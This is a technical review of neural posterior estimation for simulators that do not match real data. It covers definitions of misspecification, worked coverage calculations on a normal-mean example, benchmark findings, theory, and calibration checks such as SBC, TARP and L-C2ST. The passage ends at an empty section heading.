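# Calibration of Neural Posterior Estimators Under a Misspecified Simulator

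## Neural posterior estimation, calibration and misspecification

Neural posterior estimation (NPE) is a method for inferring the parameters of a computer simulation from data. A researcher runs the simulation many times under different parameter settings and trains a neural network on the results. Given a real data set, the trained network returns a probability distribution over the settings that could have produced it. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) lists applications in astrophysics, neuroscience and hydrology.

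Users of NPE need the estimated posterior to have the right width as well as the right centre. A 90% interval for a rate, for example, should contain the true rate in about nine cases out of ten. An estimator is calibrated if its intervals achieve their stated coverage at every level. Researchers usually test calibration on simulated data, where they know the true parameter values. But the simulator only imitates the process that produces real data, so an estimator can pass these tests and still be miscalibrated on real data.

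### An epidemic simulator

A simulator is a program that takes parameters θ, adds random noise and produces data x. A common example from epidemiology divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Its parameters are the infection rate β and the recovery rate γ. Infection is partly random, so two runs with the same β and γ give different daily counts. In *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022) used a version of this model and reduced each run to six numbers: the mean, median and maximum number of infections, the day of the peak, the day the outbreak reached half its total, and the correlation between one day's count and the next.

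Bayesian inference starts from a prior p(θ), which expresses what the researcher believes about β and γ before looking at the data. The likelihood p(x|θ) is the probability (for continuous data, the probability density) of the data x when the simulator runs at setting θ. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x)=\int p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

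The denominator p(x) is the prior predictive distribution, the distribution of simulated data when θ comes from the prior. The model posterior is the exact p(θ|x) under the chosen simulator and prior, whether or not they are correct.

For most simulators, nobody can compute the likelihood, because that would require summing the probabilities of all the random paths through the program that produce the same x. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the classical way to draw samples from a posterior, needs likelihood values, so it cannot be used for these simulators. NPE needs only forward runs of the program, which are easy to produce.

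### How the network learns a posterior

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain the training with a simulator of a thrown ball, where θ is the throwing angle and x the distance. Draw an angle from the prior, run the simulator to get a distance, and repeat until there are, in their case, 1,000 pairs. Then fit a network q(θ|x), which takes x as input and returns a distribution over θ, by minimising

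$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{(\theta,x)\sim p(\theta,x)}\big[-\log q(\theta\mid x)\big].$$

The loss is small when the network assigns high probability to the parameters that generated each simulated data set. For a throw of 13 metres, the correct posterior has two peaks, because a throw can travel that far at either a low or a high angle. A flexible enough network can represent both peaks.

A short rearrangement shows what the loss controls:

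$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid x)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid x)\big)\Big]+\text{a constant}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The constant does not depend on the network, so minimising the loss pulls q towards the model posterior, on average over data sets from the prior predictive distribution. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* that a user would want to average over real data instead. Nobody knows the distribution of real data, so training uses the prior predictive distribution, which amounts to assuming that the two are the same. A data set that the simulator almost never produces adds almost nothing to the loss, so training barely constrains the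 network's output for it.

The averaging can hurt even when the simulator is correct, because a network can have a low average loss and still approximate the posterior poorly at the one observation that matters. Kelly and colleagues call this discrepancy the amortization gap. They cite a detailed model of a brain cell in which 99.98% of the runs with parameters drawn from the prior contained undefined features.

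Raw data sets may be long and vary in size, so most estimators have two parts. A summary network compresses the data into a short vector of learned summary statistics, and an inference network turns that vector into a distribution over θ. The two networks train together on the same loss. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), who describe a software library for this kind of inference in *BayesFlow 2*, recommend a vector with at least twice as many entries as there are parameters. Researchers can also choose the summaries by hand, as Ward and colleagues did for the epidemic.

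Such an estimator is amortized, meaning that it is trained once and then estimates the posterior for any new data set in moments. Schmitt and colleagues mention an application to more than a million data sets for which MCMC would have taken years.

No trained network matches the model posterior perfectly, and the difference is called the approximation error. It arises because the optimiser may stop short of the best network, the number of simulations is finite, and the network may be too limited to represent the posterior. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) separates the errors from these three causes for a related class of networks, and uses "approximation error" only for the last. Here the term covers all three.

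### Credible regions and coverage

A credible region at level 1−α is a set of parameter values that holds probability 1−α under the reported posterior. Ward and colleagues use the highest-density region (HDR), which is the smallest such set. Coverage is the fraction of cases in which the region contains the true parameter θ*:

$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}_{(\theta^*,x)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\theta^*\in \mathrm{HDR}_{q(\theta\mid x)}(1-\alpha)\big\}\Big].$$

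A calibrated estimator has coverage equal to the stated level, 1−α, for every α. An estimator is overconfident if its coverage is below the stated level and conservative if it is above. Ward and colleagues consider conservative errors less harmful, since overconfident ones can lead to false scientific conclusions. Correct coverage alone does not make an estimator useful, because one that returned the prior for every data set would be perfectly calibrated but would add no information.

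If θ* comes from the prior and x from the simulator, the model posterior is mathematically guaranteed to have exactly the stated coverage. Simulation-based calibration (SBC), the usual check on simulated data, relies on this guarantee, which does not hold for pairs (θ*, x) from any other source.

Even where it holds, the guarantee is an average over parameter values. A frequentist confidence set must meet a stricter standard. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) defines it as a set that contains the fixed true value with at least the stated probability over repetitions of the experiment. A calibrated posterior estimator could be overconfident for fast epidemics and conservative for slow ones, if the two errors cancel in the average. Someone who studies only fast epidemics would then get intervals that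 are too narrow.

### Three definitions of misspecification

Researchers do not agree on what makes a simulator "misspecified". The appliedAI review *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference* lists the lack of a common definition as an open problem. Three definitions are in use, and a simulator can be misspecified under one but not another.

The classical definition of misspecification concerns only the likelihood. *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) defines a simulator as misspecified if the true data-generating distribution p* lies outside the family {p(x|θ)}, so that no parameter setting reproduces it. "Misspecification" has this meaning below unless another sense is stated. Ward and colleagues built an example by altering the epidemic data so that 5% of weekend infections were counted on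 the following Monday instead. The simulator does not model reporting delays, and no choice of β and γ can make it do so. Ward and colleagues also remark that every simulator is wrong to some extent. The classical definition is therefore a poor guide to action, because it does not distinguish trivial flaws from ruinous ones.

Schmitt and colleagues propose a definition with a tolerance. They call a model well specified if

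$$\mathbb{D}\big[p(x)\,\|\,p^*(x)\big]<\vartheta ,$$

where 𝔻 is a divergence between the prior predictive distribution and the distribution of real data, and ϑ is a threshold that the user sets. For 𝔻 they choose the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which works from average similarities within and between two samples. The difference between the two distributions is the simulation gap. Under this definition a small flaw in the simulator may pass, while a bad prior counts as misspecification even if the simulator is perfect. If every real outbreak is a fast one and the prior spreads its weight over slow ones, the two distributions differ, and training spends most of its simulations in the wrong place. The weak point is ϑ. Nothing in the definition links a given gap to a given loss of coverage.

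Incompatibility, the remaining definition, concerns summary statistics. Let b(θ) be the expected summaries under the simulator at setting θ, and b* the expected summaries of real data. Kelly and colleagues call the model incompatible if

$$\epsilon^*=\inf_{\theta}\,\rho\big(b^*,b(\theta)\big)>0 ,$$

where ρ is a distance. In words, no parameter setting brings the expected summaries into line with reality.

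The simplest test case of Ward and colleagues illustrates how compatibility depends on the choice of summaries. The simulator draws 100 measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the summaries are the sample mean and sample variance. The real measurements have variance 2, so the expected sample variance is off by 1 for every θ, and the model is incompatible. If the sample mean is the only summary, some θ matches its expected value exactly and the model is compatible, although the simulator is as wrong as before.

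### The pseudo-true parameter

When no parameter setting reproduces reality, one of them may still come closest. The pseudo-true parameter is that value:

$$\theta^{\dagger}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{D}\big(p^*,\,p(\cdot\mid\theta)\big).$$

The pseudo-true value depends on the discrepancy 𝔻, so it is undefined unless 𝔻 is stated. In the epidemic example, a discrepancy that gives most weight to the height of the peak may lead to a different pair (β, γ) than one that emphasizes day-to-day correlation.

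The real parameter is distinct from the pseudo-true one. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) consider quantities such as the average effect of a treatment, which have a meaning in the world however wrong the model is. A recovery rate is similar, since a doctor could measure it by following patients. Andrews and colleagues asked when a Bayesian who cares about the real quantity should settle on the pseudo-true one. In the linear problems they study, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value only under priors that treat the misfit as negligible, and that still treat it as being as small as possible after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong. They find such priors implausible in many applications.

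### What "calibrated on real data" can mean

A network's estimate of the posterior can be wrong in two ways. Approximation error is the difference between the network's output and the model posterior, and model error is the difference between the model posterior and what the data really imply about θ. A converged MCMC run, where one is possible, leaves only model error. A network also has approximation error, and Kühmichel and colleagues warn that under a simulation gap its output may no longer correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

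The normal example isolates the model error because it involves no neural network. With 100 measurements, an assumed variance of 1 and a wide prior, the model posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the real variance is 5, the sample mean scatters around θ with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the exact 95% interval contains θ only 62% of the time.

Cannon and colleagues ran this same case with neural estimators trained on the sample mean and standard deviation. When the simulator was correct, NPE closely matched the model posterior. When the real variance was 5, NPE's output was unusable and lay in an entirely different region from that of a related method, neural likelihood estimation. The real data had a standard deviation near 2.2, far outside the training range, so approximation error was added to the model error.

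"Calibrated on real data" can therefore mean that the network agrees with the model posterior at the real observations, that its regions cover the real parameter at the stated rate, or that they cover the pseudo-true parameter at that rate. The table applies all three definitions to the exact 95% interval in the normal example. Its last row adds a case where the variance is right but the measuring instrument reads 0.5 too high.

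| Real data | Agrees with model posterior | Covers pseudo-true mean | Covers real mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1, as simulated | exactly | 95% | 95% |
| Variance 2 | exactly | 83% | 83% |
| Variance 5 | exactly | 62% | 62% |
| Variance 1, instrument reads 0.5 high | exactly | 95% | 0.1% |

The faulty instrument is the most troubling case. The simulator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly when its mean is set 0.5 above the real mean, so it is both well specified in the classical sense and compatible. No comparison of simulated and real measurements could detect the fault, yet the interval almost never contains the real mean. Andrews and colleagues describe a similar problem in economics, where a model can fit the observed data and still estimate a different effect from the one the researcher wants.

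Published results do not always make clear which meaning applies, and "coverage" can refer to either. Ward and colleagues measured coverage of the real parameter, which they could do because they had introduced the flaws themselves and knew θ* for each of 1,000 altered data sets per task. Cannon and colleagues measured agreement with the model posterior. They noted that under a wrong simulator even a perfect approximation of that posterior would generally miss the stated coverage of the real parameter, so they asked how often the network's region contains parameters drawn from the model posterior for the altered data. Every row of the table is perfectly calibrated by that measure. Cannon and colleagues left open whether the model posterior is the right target when a user suspects misspecification.

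Econometricians usually aim for coverage of the pseudo-true parameter, which corrected standard errors can achieve in large samples. An ordinary posterior does not achieve it, as the rows for variance 2 and 5 show.

The available checks differ in the same way. SBC tests agreement with the model posterior, but only on data from the simulator. Comparing the network with a slower, exact method on the real observation tests that agreement where the user needs it, but does not test for model error. Testing coverage of the real parameter requires labelled real data, meaning observations whose true parameters someone has measured independently. Without such data, the user must assume some limit on the misfit because, as Andrews and colleagues observe, if the misfit can take any form, every parameter value is compatible with every distribution of data.

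## How a wrong simulator breaks calibration

A wrong simulator can cause model error, approximation error or both. These errors need different remedies because a better network reduces approximation error but not model error. The normal example is simple enough that both can be calculated.

### Model error

In the version that Cannon and colleagues used, the mean θ has the prior N(0, 5²), and the summaries of the 100 values are their mean m and standard deviation (SD) s. To create data that the simulator cannot match, they added independent Gaussian noise with SD σ to every value, which raises the variance from 1 to 1 + σ².

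The exact posterior ignores s. Under the simulator, s has the same distribution for every θ, and in normal samples it is independent of m, so it cancels from Bayes' theorem:

$$p(\theta\mid m,s)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,p(m\mid\theta)\,p(s)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,p(m\mid\theta).$$

The posterior's standard deviation therefore stays at about 0.1, while the real mean scatters around θ with standard deviation 0.1√(1+σ²). The exact 95% interval has

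$$\text{coverage}=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)-1 ,$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At σ = 1 and σ = 2 this gives the 83% and 62% of the earlier table, and no amount of computation would improve them.

The same mismatch arises in large samples from most models. For a single parameter, let H be the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the pseudo-true value, and V the variance of its slope from one real observation to the next. With n observations, the posterior variance is about 1/(nH), while the actual variance of the estimate is about V/(nH²). The two agree if V = H, which is guaranteed only when the simulator is correct. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) notes that when the model is wrong, exact posteriors generally fail to cover the pseudo-true value at the stated rate even in large samples. In the normal example,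 H is 1 and V is 1 + σ², so the posterior is too narrow. A posterior can also be too wide. If the real variance were 0.5 instead of 1, the 95% interval would cover θ 99.4% of the time.

Taking more draws does not change any of these percentages, because the interval and the scatter of the mean shrink at the same rate. Bias is worse, because coverage falls as the number of draws grows. Suppose the measuring instrument adds 0.2 to every value and the noise is exactly as simulated. The 95% interval then covers the real mean 83% of the time with 25 draws, 48% with 100, and 2% with 400. The interval narrows around the wrong value, so a researcher who responds to doubts by collecting more data becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Widening every interval by a factor of √2 would correct the noise case with σ = 1 at any sample size, but no fixed factor would correct the bias at every sample size.

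### Approximation error

The exact posterior does not depend on the SD, but a network has to learn this from simulations, and it can do so only over the range of SDs in its training set. For 100 draws, the simulated SD averages about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 across simulations. The largest value in 100,000 simulations is around 1.3. The real SD is typically 1.41 at σ = 1, about 6 standard deviations above the simulated average, and 2.24 at σ = 2, about 17 above it.

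A small flaw in the network can greatly reduce coverage at that distance. Suppose its posterior has the right width, but the centre moves up by 0.2 for every unit by which s exceeds 1. On simulated data s differs from 1 by about 0.07, so the centre is off by about 0.014, a seventh of the posterior standard deviation. The flaw adds 0.01 to the average loss and lowers the coverage of the 95% interval to 94.8%, a difference that only a very large test on simulated data could detect. At σ = 2 the same flaw moves the centre by 0.25, and the interval covers the real mean only 39% of the time, compared with 62% for the exact posterior. Real networks are not linear, so outside the training range their errors can grow faster than this or change direction.

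Cannon and colleagues found that accuracy declined similarly with every random seed they used for training. But the way any particular network would fail was unpredictable, so they saw no way to model the bias and subtract it.

The table adds two cases in which only one of the failures occurs. In the first, the real values have the right variance, but each correlates with the next (correlation 1/3), so their mean is less precise than the simulator implies. Both summaries look ordinary, so the network does not have to extrapolate, but the exact interval is overconfident. In the second, a coding error doubles the recorded SD. The exact posterior is unaffected, but the network receives an input unlike any in its training set.

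| Flaw in the real data | Coverage of exact 95% interval | Typical distance of the SD from its simulated average, in simulated standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | within 1 or 2 |
| Correlated values | 84% | within 1 or 2 |
| Every value 0.2 too high | 48% | within 1 or 2 |
| Recorded SD doubled | 95% | 14 |
| Extra noise, σ = 1 | 83% | 6 |
| Extra noise, σ = 2 | 62% | 17 |
| Extra noise, σ = 3 | 46% | 30 |
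| Extra noise, σ = 4 | 37% | 44 |

A larger data set also makes the extrapolation worse. With 400 draws, the simulated SD has a standard deviation of only 0.035, so the real SD at σ = 1 lies 12 standard deviations from the simulated mean instead of 6.

The SD carries no information about θ, so including it can only do harm here. Cannon and colleagues found that every method did better when trained on the 100 raw values than on the two summaries. They suggest that the misspecified SD acts as noise alongside the one informative summary. This gives anyone picking summaries by hand a reason to drop those that the simulator reproduces badly and that carry little information about the parameters.

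Extrapolation does not always fail. *Likelihood-Free Parameter Estimation with Neural Bayes Estimators* (2022) describes a network that was trained on data from a linear regression and then applied to several non-linear data sets. Each time, its fit was similar to that of the exact posterior median. With Gaussian noise, that median is close to a linear function of the data, which a network can probably extrapolate easily. The test covered only point estimates, so it does not show whether intervals would also have been close to the exact ones.

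### The first benchmark

Earlier benchmarks compared neural methods on data from a correct simulator, and some methods were overconfident even then. Cannon and colleagues ran the first benchmark with wrong simulators. Alongside NPE, they tested neural likelihood estimation (NLE), which learns p(x|θ) and then samples the posterior with MCMC, and neural ratio estimation (NRE), which trains a classifier to learn the ratio of p(x|θ) to p(x). Their baseline was approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), an older method that uses no neural network. It ran the simulator 100,000 times and kept the 1% of parameter values whose output was closest to the data.

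They used three tasks: the normal example, a model of market volatility, and a five-parameter model that generates four points in a plane. For each task they simulated 50 data sets and altered each data set at five levels, from no change at σ = 0 to a severe change at σ = 4.

To isolate approximation error, Cannon and colleagues measured how much of the model posterior falls inside the network's region, instead of coverage of the real parameter. Their score consists of two averages:

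$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta\in \mathrm{HDR}(y)\}\big]\Big].$$

For the exact posterior, the inner average equals 1−α at every data set y. The outer average can therefore run over any collection of data sets, including altered ones, and its score still equals the nominal level. The score requires an exact sampler, so the chosen tasks all have one.

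All the neural methods deteriorated as the alterations grew. In the normal example, their posteriors became less conservative and varied more from one trained network to the next, and NRE held up best at high levels of alteration. In the volatility model, no method was satisfactory across all levels. Changing the size or type of network made no qualitative difference, but changing the number of simulations sometimes did. In the normal example with summaries, Cannon and colleagues labelled NPE's results unusable at three levels when they trained on 1,000 simulations, at one level with 10,000, and at none with 100,000. Its coverage was poor even with 100,000 simulations.

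They also tried two remedies from the wider literature on neural networks. An ensemble averages the posteriors of several networks trained with different random seeds. The idea is that these posteriors will differ outside the training range, making their average suitably wide. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights at which the loss stays low even when the weights change slightly, because such networks often generalise better.

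| Task | Alteration | Sharpness-aware training | ABC baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal example with mean and SD | noise added to every value | helped NPE substantially; somewhat harmful to NLE and NRE at high levels | conservative at every level |
| Market volatility | a stretch of 16 out of 100 values scaled up | clear effect only on NLE, which remained unusable | not conservative, probably because of bias |
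| Points in a plane | noise added to the points | some benefit for NRE and NLE, none for NPE | slightly overconfident at the highest level |

The ensembles helped in most settings, but an ensemble was not always more conservative than its most conservative member, or even than its average member. Averaging the networks does not help if they all err in the same direction.

ABC did well on two of the three tasks, probably in part because it never extrapolates. Every parameter value it returns was used to run a simulation, though the output may not be very close to the data. Still, the alterations in this benchmark were simple and known in advance, and even a perfect score would not rule out model error.

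### When two neural methods disagree

Extrapolation can also send two methods to different answers on the same data. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, use a moving-average simulator,

$$y_t=w_t+\theta\,w_{t-1},\qquad w_t\sim N(0,1),$$

with a uniform prior on θ between −1 and 1. The summaries are the sample variance and the covariance between successive values, and their expected values under the simulator are 1 + θ² and θ. The real data are 100 values from a quite different process, a stochastic volatility model whose variance is about 0.0007 and whose successive values have no covariance. The simulator cannot produce an expected variance below 1, so the model is incompatible. The closest match in ordinary distance is θ = 0, which is also the sensible answer for a series without covariance.

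NPE concentrated near 0, as one would hope, but NLE concentrated at the boundary of the allowed range. Kelly and colleagues explain that the summaries are roughly Gaussian under this simulator, so the learned likelihood measures misfit relative to how much the summaries vary. By this measure, the observation is about 7.1 units away at θ = 0 but only about 6.3 at θ = ±1, where the simulated series vary more, so the likelihood favours the extremes.

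The simulator's exact posterior does not favour them. For 100 values this close to zero, its density is roughly proportional to √(1−θ²), which is broad and peaks at 0. NLE's answer therefore came from an approximation error, because it applied a Gaussian shape far out in a tail where that shape no longer holds. NPE avoided that error here but not in the normal example, and its training did not guarantee the better result. Kelly and colleagues say it is hard to predict which of the two methods will handle a given flaw.

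### Why sequential training can make it worse

An apparent solution is to run more simulations near the real data, which sequential methods do in rounds. After the first round, the researcher evaluates the network at the real observation, draws new parameters from the resulting posterior, simulates data with them and trains the network again. If the first posterior is roughly right, later rounds put the simulations where they are most useful.

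A wrong simulator can turn this into a loop that compounds the error. In the normal example with θ = 5 and σ = 2, suppose the first network places its posterior near 7. The second round then simulates with θ near 7, so the simulated means cluster around 7, while the simulated SDs still cluster around 1 because θ doesn't affect them. The real mean, which was well inside the training range in the first round, is now outside it, as the real SD already was.

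Cannon and colleagues thought later rounds were highly unlikely to correct a poor first round, so they left sequential methods out of their benchmark. Kelly and colleagues (2026) add that very wide priors can also lead to a poor first round, and later rounds may then fail to converge.

### What theory guarantees

The first detailed statistical theory of NPE, which Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024) presented in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, assumes that the simulator can match the data. They proved two main results. As the data set and the number of simulations grow, the network's posterior concentrates on parameter values whose expected summaries match the real ones. If the model posterior becomes Gaussian and calibrated, the network's posterior does too, provided that the network's error shrinks faster than the posterior's width. For five parameters,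 ten summaries and 1,000 observations, they calculate that this requires at least about 178,000 simulations under one assumption about smoothness.

Both results require compatibility, which means that for some θ the simulator must produce summaries like the observed ones, even if it is wrong in other ways. Without compatibility, Frazier and colleagues write, there is "no hope" that the network learns the posterior at the observation. Compatibility alone does not guarantee calibration. The second result shows only that the network is calibrated if the model posterior is, so it does not help in the case of the correlated values, where the model posterior is overconfident.

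Frazier and colleagues tested the role of compatibility with a two-parameter moving-average simulator whose expected variance is always at least 1. They fixed the observed variance at either 0.99 or 0.01 and raised the number of training simulations from n to n², where n is the number of observations. The extra simulations moved the network closer to the exact posterior at 0.99 but did not help at 0.01. Both values are below the simulator's minimum expected variance, but what matters for the network is whether some simulations fall near the observed value. With 1,000 observations and both parameters at zero, the sample variance scatters around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the training set contains many values near 0.99 and none near 0.01.

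In March 2025, Kelly and colleagues described the theory of neural estimators under misspecification as still unexplored, although ABC already had a rigorous theory. ABC is known to concentrate on the parameter value that brings the expected summaries closest to the real ones, but its intervals generally lack valid coverage.

The 2026 paper by Kelly and colleagues supplies part of what was missing. It starts from the amortization gap at the observed summaries s_y, which is the extra loss there from having trained on average performance. The gap splits into two parts:

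$$\Delta_{\text{am}}(s_y)=\Delta_{\text{est}}(s_y)+\Delta_{\text{oos}}(s_y).$$

The estimation part Δ_est depends on how densely the simulations cover the neighbourhood of s_y. The extrapolation part Δ_oos arises when s_y lies outside the simulator's range. Under smoothness conditions, they prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{est}}(s_y)\le 4C_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\|s-s_y\|\big]+2C_2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\|s-s_y\|^2\big]}+2C_3\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\|s-s_y\|^{\kappa}\big].$$

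The averages run over simulated summaries s, and w is each simulation's weight in training, which is 1 in ordinary NPE. The constants reflect how sharply the network's output and the model posterior change with the summaries, and κ is a smoothness exponent greater than 1. All three terms shrink when the weights favour simulations close to s_y. Kelly and colleagues call such weighting preconditioning. A weight that depends only on s multiplies every θ for that s by the same amount, so it leaves p(θ|s) unchanged. Unlike sequential training, preconditioning selects simulations by their distance from the data and does not rely on the network's first guess.

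The bound does not control Δ_oos, and weighting cannot supply simulations that the simulator never produces. One of their experiments illustrates this with a simulator that draws 200 positive values from a Weibull distribution with unknown shape. The real data include 5% contamination from a normal distribution centred on −1, so their minimum is negative, which the simulator cannot reproduce. Over 100 repetitions, the 95% intervals of ordinary NPE never contained the pseudo-true shape. Preconditioning alone raised coverage to between 17% and 19%, depending on the weights. Adding an explicit allowance for errors in the summaries raised it to between 85% and 98%. The wide prior in this test also produced extreme simulations, so contamination alone does not explain the 0% coverage of ordinary NPE.

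In a second experiment, the simulator generates six interacting time series with zero mean, but the real series have a small constant drift. Ordinary NPE apparently learned almost nothing about the noise level, although it covered the true value in 100% of repetitions. The true value was 0.1, and the posterior had a bias of 0.40 and a root-mean-square error of 0.49. The prior, which was uniform between 0 and 1, would give the same figures.

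More recent guarantees are sharper, but they concern average performance. Li and Tang (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, study a summary network and an inference network trained together. They give explicit error bounds for finite numbers of simulations in two settings, one of which is independent data from an exponential family, the class that includes the normal distribution. To bring the expected error down to 1/n for data sets of n observations, the number of simulations needs to grow only polynomially in n, although the network's input gets longer with every observation. The expected error is an average over the prior predictive distribution, so the bound does little to limit the error on a data set that the simulator rarely or never produces.

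The training loss alone cannot provide a guarantee for such a data set. Changing a trained network's output only for data that the simulator never produces does not affect the training loss or any test result on simulated data, but it can change the posterior at the real observation arbitrarily.

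## Checking the estimator on simulated data

Tests on simulated data come first because the user knows the true parameters and can catch a badly trained network before applying it to real data. The user holds some simulations back from training, or runs new ones, and compares the network's posteriors with the parameters that produced each data set. This takes little computation for an amortized network, but a method that fits one posterior at a time must repeat its whole fitting procedure for each test data set. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) used roughly 200 days of processor time to check a typical amortized method and 2,800 days to check a typical non-amortized one.

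### Ranks

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced SBC in its present form. For a single parameter it works as follows:

1. Draw a value θ̃ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at θ̃ to get a data set x.
3. Draw L values from the network's posterior q(θ|x).
4. Count how many of them are smaller than θ̃. This count is the rank of θ̃, a whole number between 0 and L.
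5. Repeat N times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

With several parameters, each gets its own histogram. The method works because, given x, θ̃ is a draw from the model posterior. If q equals the model posterior, θ̃ and the L values are L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat apart from random variation.

The shape of the histogram helps identify the fault. If the posteriors are too narrow, θ̃ often lies above or below nearly all the draws, and the histogram is U-shaped. A normal posterior with half the correct standard deviation would put about a third of the ranks in the outermost 5% of positions. If the posteriors are too wide, θ̃ tends to land in the middle of the draws, and the histogram has a central hump. Bias shifts the ranks in the opposite direction. If the draws are too high, few of them lie below θ̃, so low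 ranks are too common.

Some unevenness is due to chance, so Talts and colleagues draw a band that should contain 99% of the bar heights if the ranks are uniform. They suggest about 20 simulations per bar. With 1,000 simulations, 999 posterior draws and 50 bars, the band runs from about 10 to 32 counts. Small deviations are hard to see in a histogram, so Modrák, Moon and colleagues track the cumulative distribution of the ranks and test its most extreme point in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2023).

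Measured coverage is also noisy. For a correct 95% interval, the measured figure will usually fall within

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{N}}$$

of 95%. That is 4.3 percentage points for 100 simulations, 1.4 for 1,000 and 0.4 for 10,000. For the slightly flawed network in the normal example, which covered 94.8% of simulated parameters, it would take about 36,000 simulations for the shortfall to reach twice its standard error.

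### Regions and reference points

Ranks computed for each parameter separately cannot reveal an error in how the parameters vary together. Modrák and colleagues built a posterior for two correlated means that had the right distribution for each mean but no correlation between them. It passed SBC on both means but failed on their sum and difference.

Coverage of highest-density regions tests all the parameters jointly. For each held-out pair (θ*, x), the share of draws from q(θ|x) with a higher density than θ* gives the level of the smallest highest-density region containing θ*. Coverage at level 1−α is the fraction of pairs whose share is below 1−α. When coverage is plotted against 1−α, the curve follows the diagonal for a calibrated estimator, falls below it for an overconfident one and lies above it for a conservative one.

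A wrong posterior can still produce a coverage plot that follows the diagonal. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, constructed one by shifting the centre of each posterior by an amount that depended only on the true parameter's value. Over all simulations, these shifts had the same spread as the errors of a correct posterior, so highest-density regions had the correct coverage at every level.

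Their alternative, Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), uses regions centred on arbitrary points. For each held-out pair, choose a reference point θ_r, draw n values from the posterior and compute

$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big\{d(\theta_j,\theta_r)<d(\theta^*,\theta_r)\big\},$$

the share of draws closer to θ_r than the true parameter is. If q is the model posterior, f is uniform between 0 and 1. Lemos and colleagues proved a converse: if coverage is correct for every way of placing the reference points, including ways that depend on the data, then q is the model posterior. TARP needs only posterior draws, so it also works for networks whose density is hard to evaluate. In a test with 256 parameters, the pixels of a galaxy image, 500 simulations were enough to expose a slightly biased sampler.

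Overconfidence looks different on a TARP curve than on a plot of highest-density coverage. When posteriors are too narrow, f is often close to 0 or 1, so the TARP curve lies above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels. Posteriors that are too wide give the reverse. In the normal example, a reference point drawn from the wide prior nearly always lies far to one side of the posterior, so f is the rank counted from the left or from the right. A constant bias then produces much the same curve as overconfidence. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) uses the highest-density rule to read its TARP plot, treating any part below the diagonal as overconfident. Its curve stayed close to the diagonal, so the mistake made little difference.

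### Testing a single data set

Ranks and coverage are averages over many data sets, so errors on different data sets can cancel. *L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) introduces a test for one chosen data set x_o. The test adapts the classifier two-sample test, which trains a classifier to distinguish draws from two distributions. If even the best possible classifier does no better than guessing, the distributions are the same.

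Nobody has draws from the model posterior at x_o, but every simulation supplies one draw from the model posterior at its own data set, namely the parameter that produced it. Linhart and colleagues therefore train the classifier on pairs. One class contains simulated pairs (θ̃, x), and the other contains the same data sets with θ drawn from q(θ|x). The best possible classifier assigns a pair to the simulated class with probability

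$$d(\theta,x)=\frac{p(\theta\mid x)}{p(\theta\mid x)+q(\theta\mid x)},$$

which is ½ wherever the network agrees with the model posterior. To test x_o, draw parameters from q(θ|x_o) and average (d − ½)². Retraining the classifier many times with shuffled class labels shows how large this average can get by chance.

L-C2ST can be applied to a real observation x_o, but its classifier learns only from simulated data sets. In the normal example at σ = 2, the classifier has to extrapolate as far as the network it is testing. An output near ½ could mean that the posterior is right, or that the classifier has learned nothing about such data. The method's guarantee assumes an optimal classifier and unlimited draws, and Linhart and colleagues acknowledge that real applications never satisfy these assumptions.

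### Overconfidence with a correct simulator

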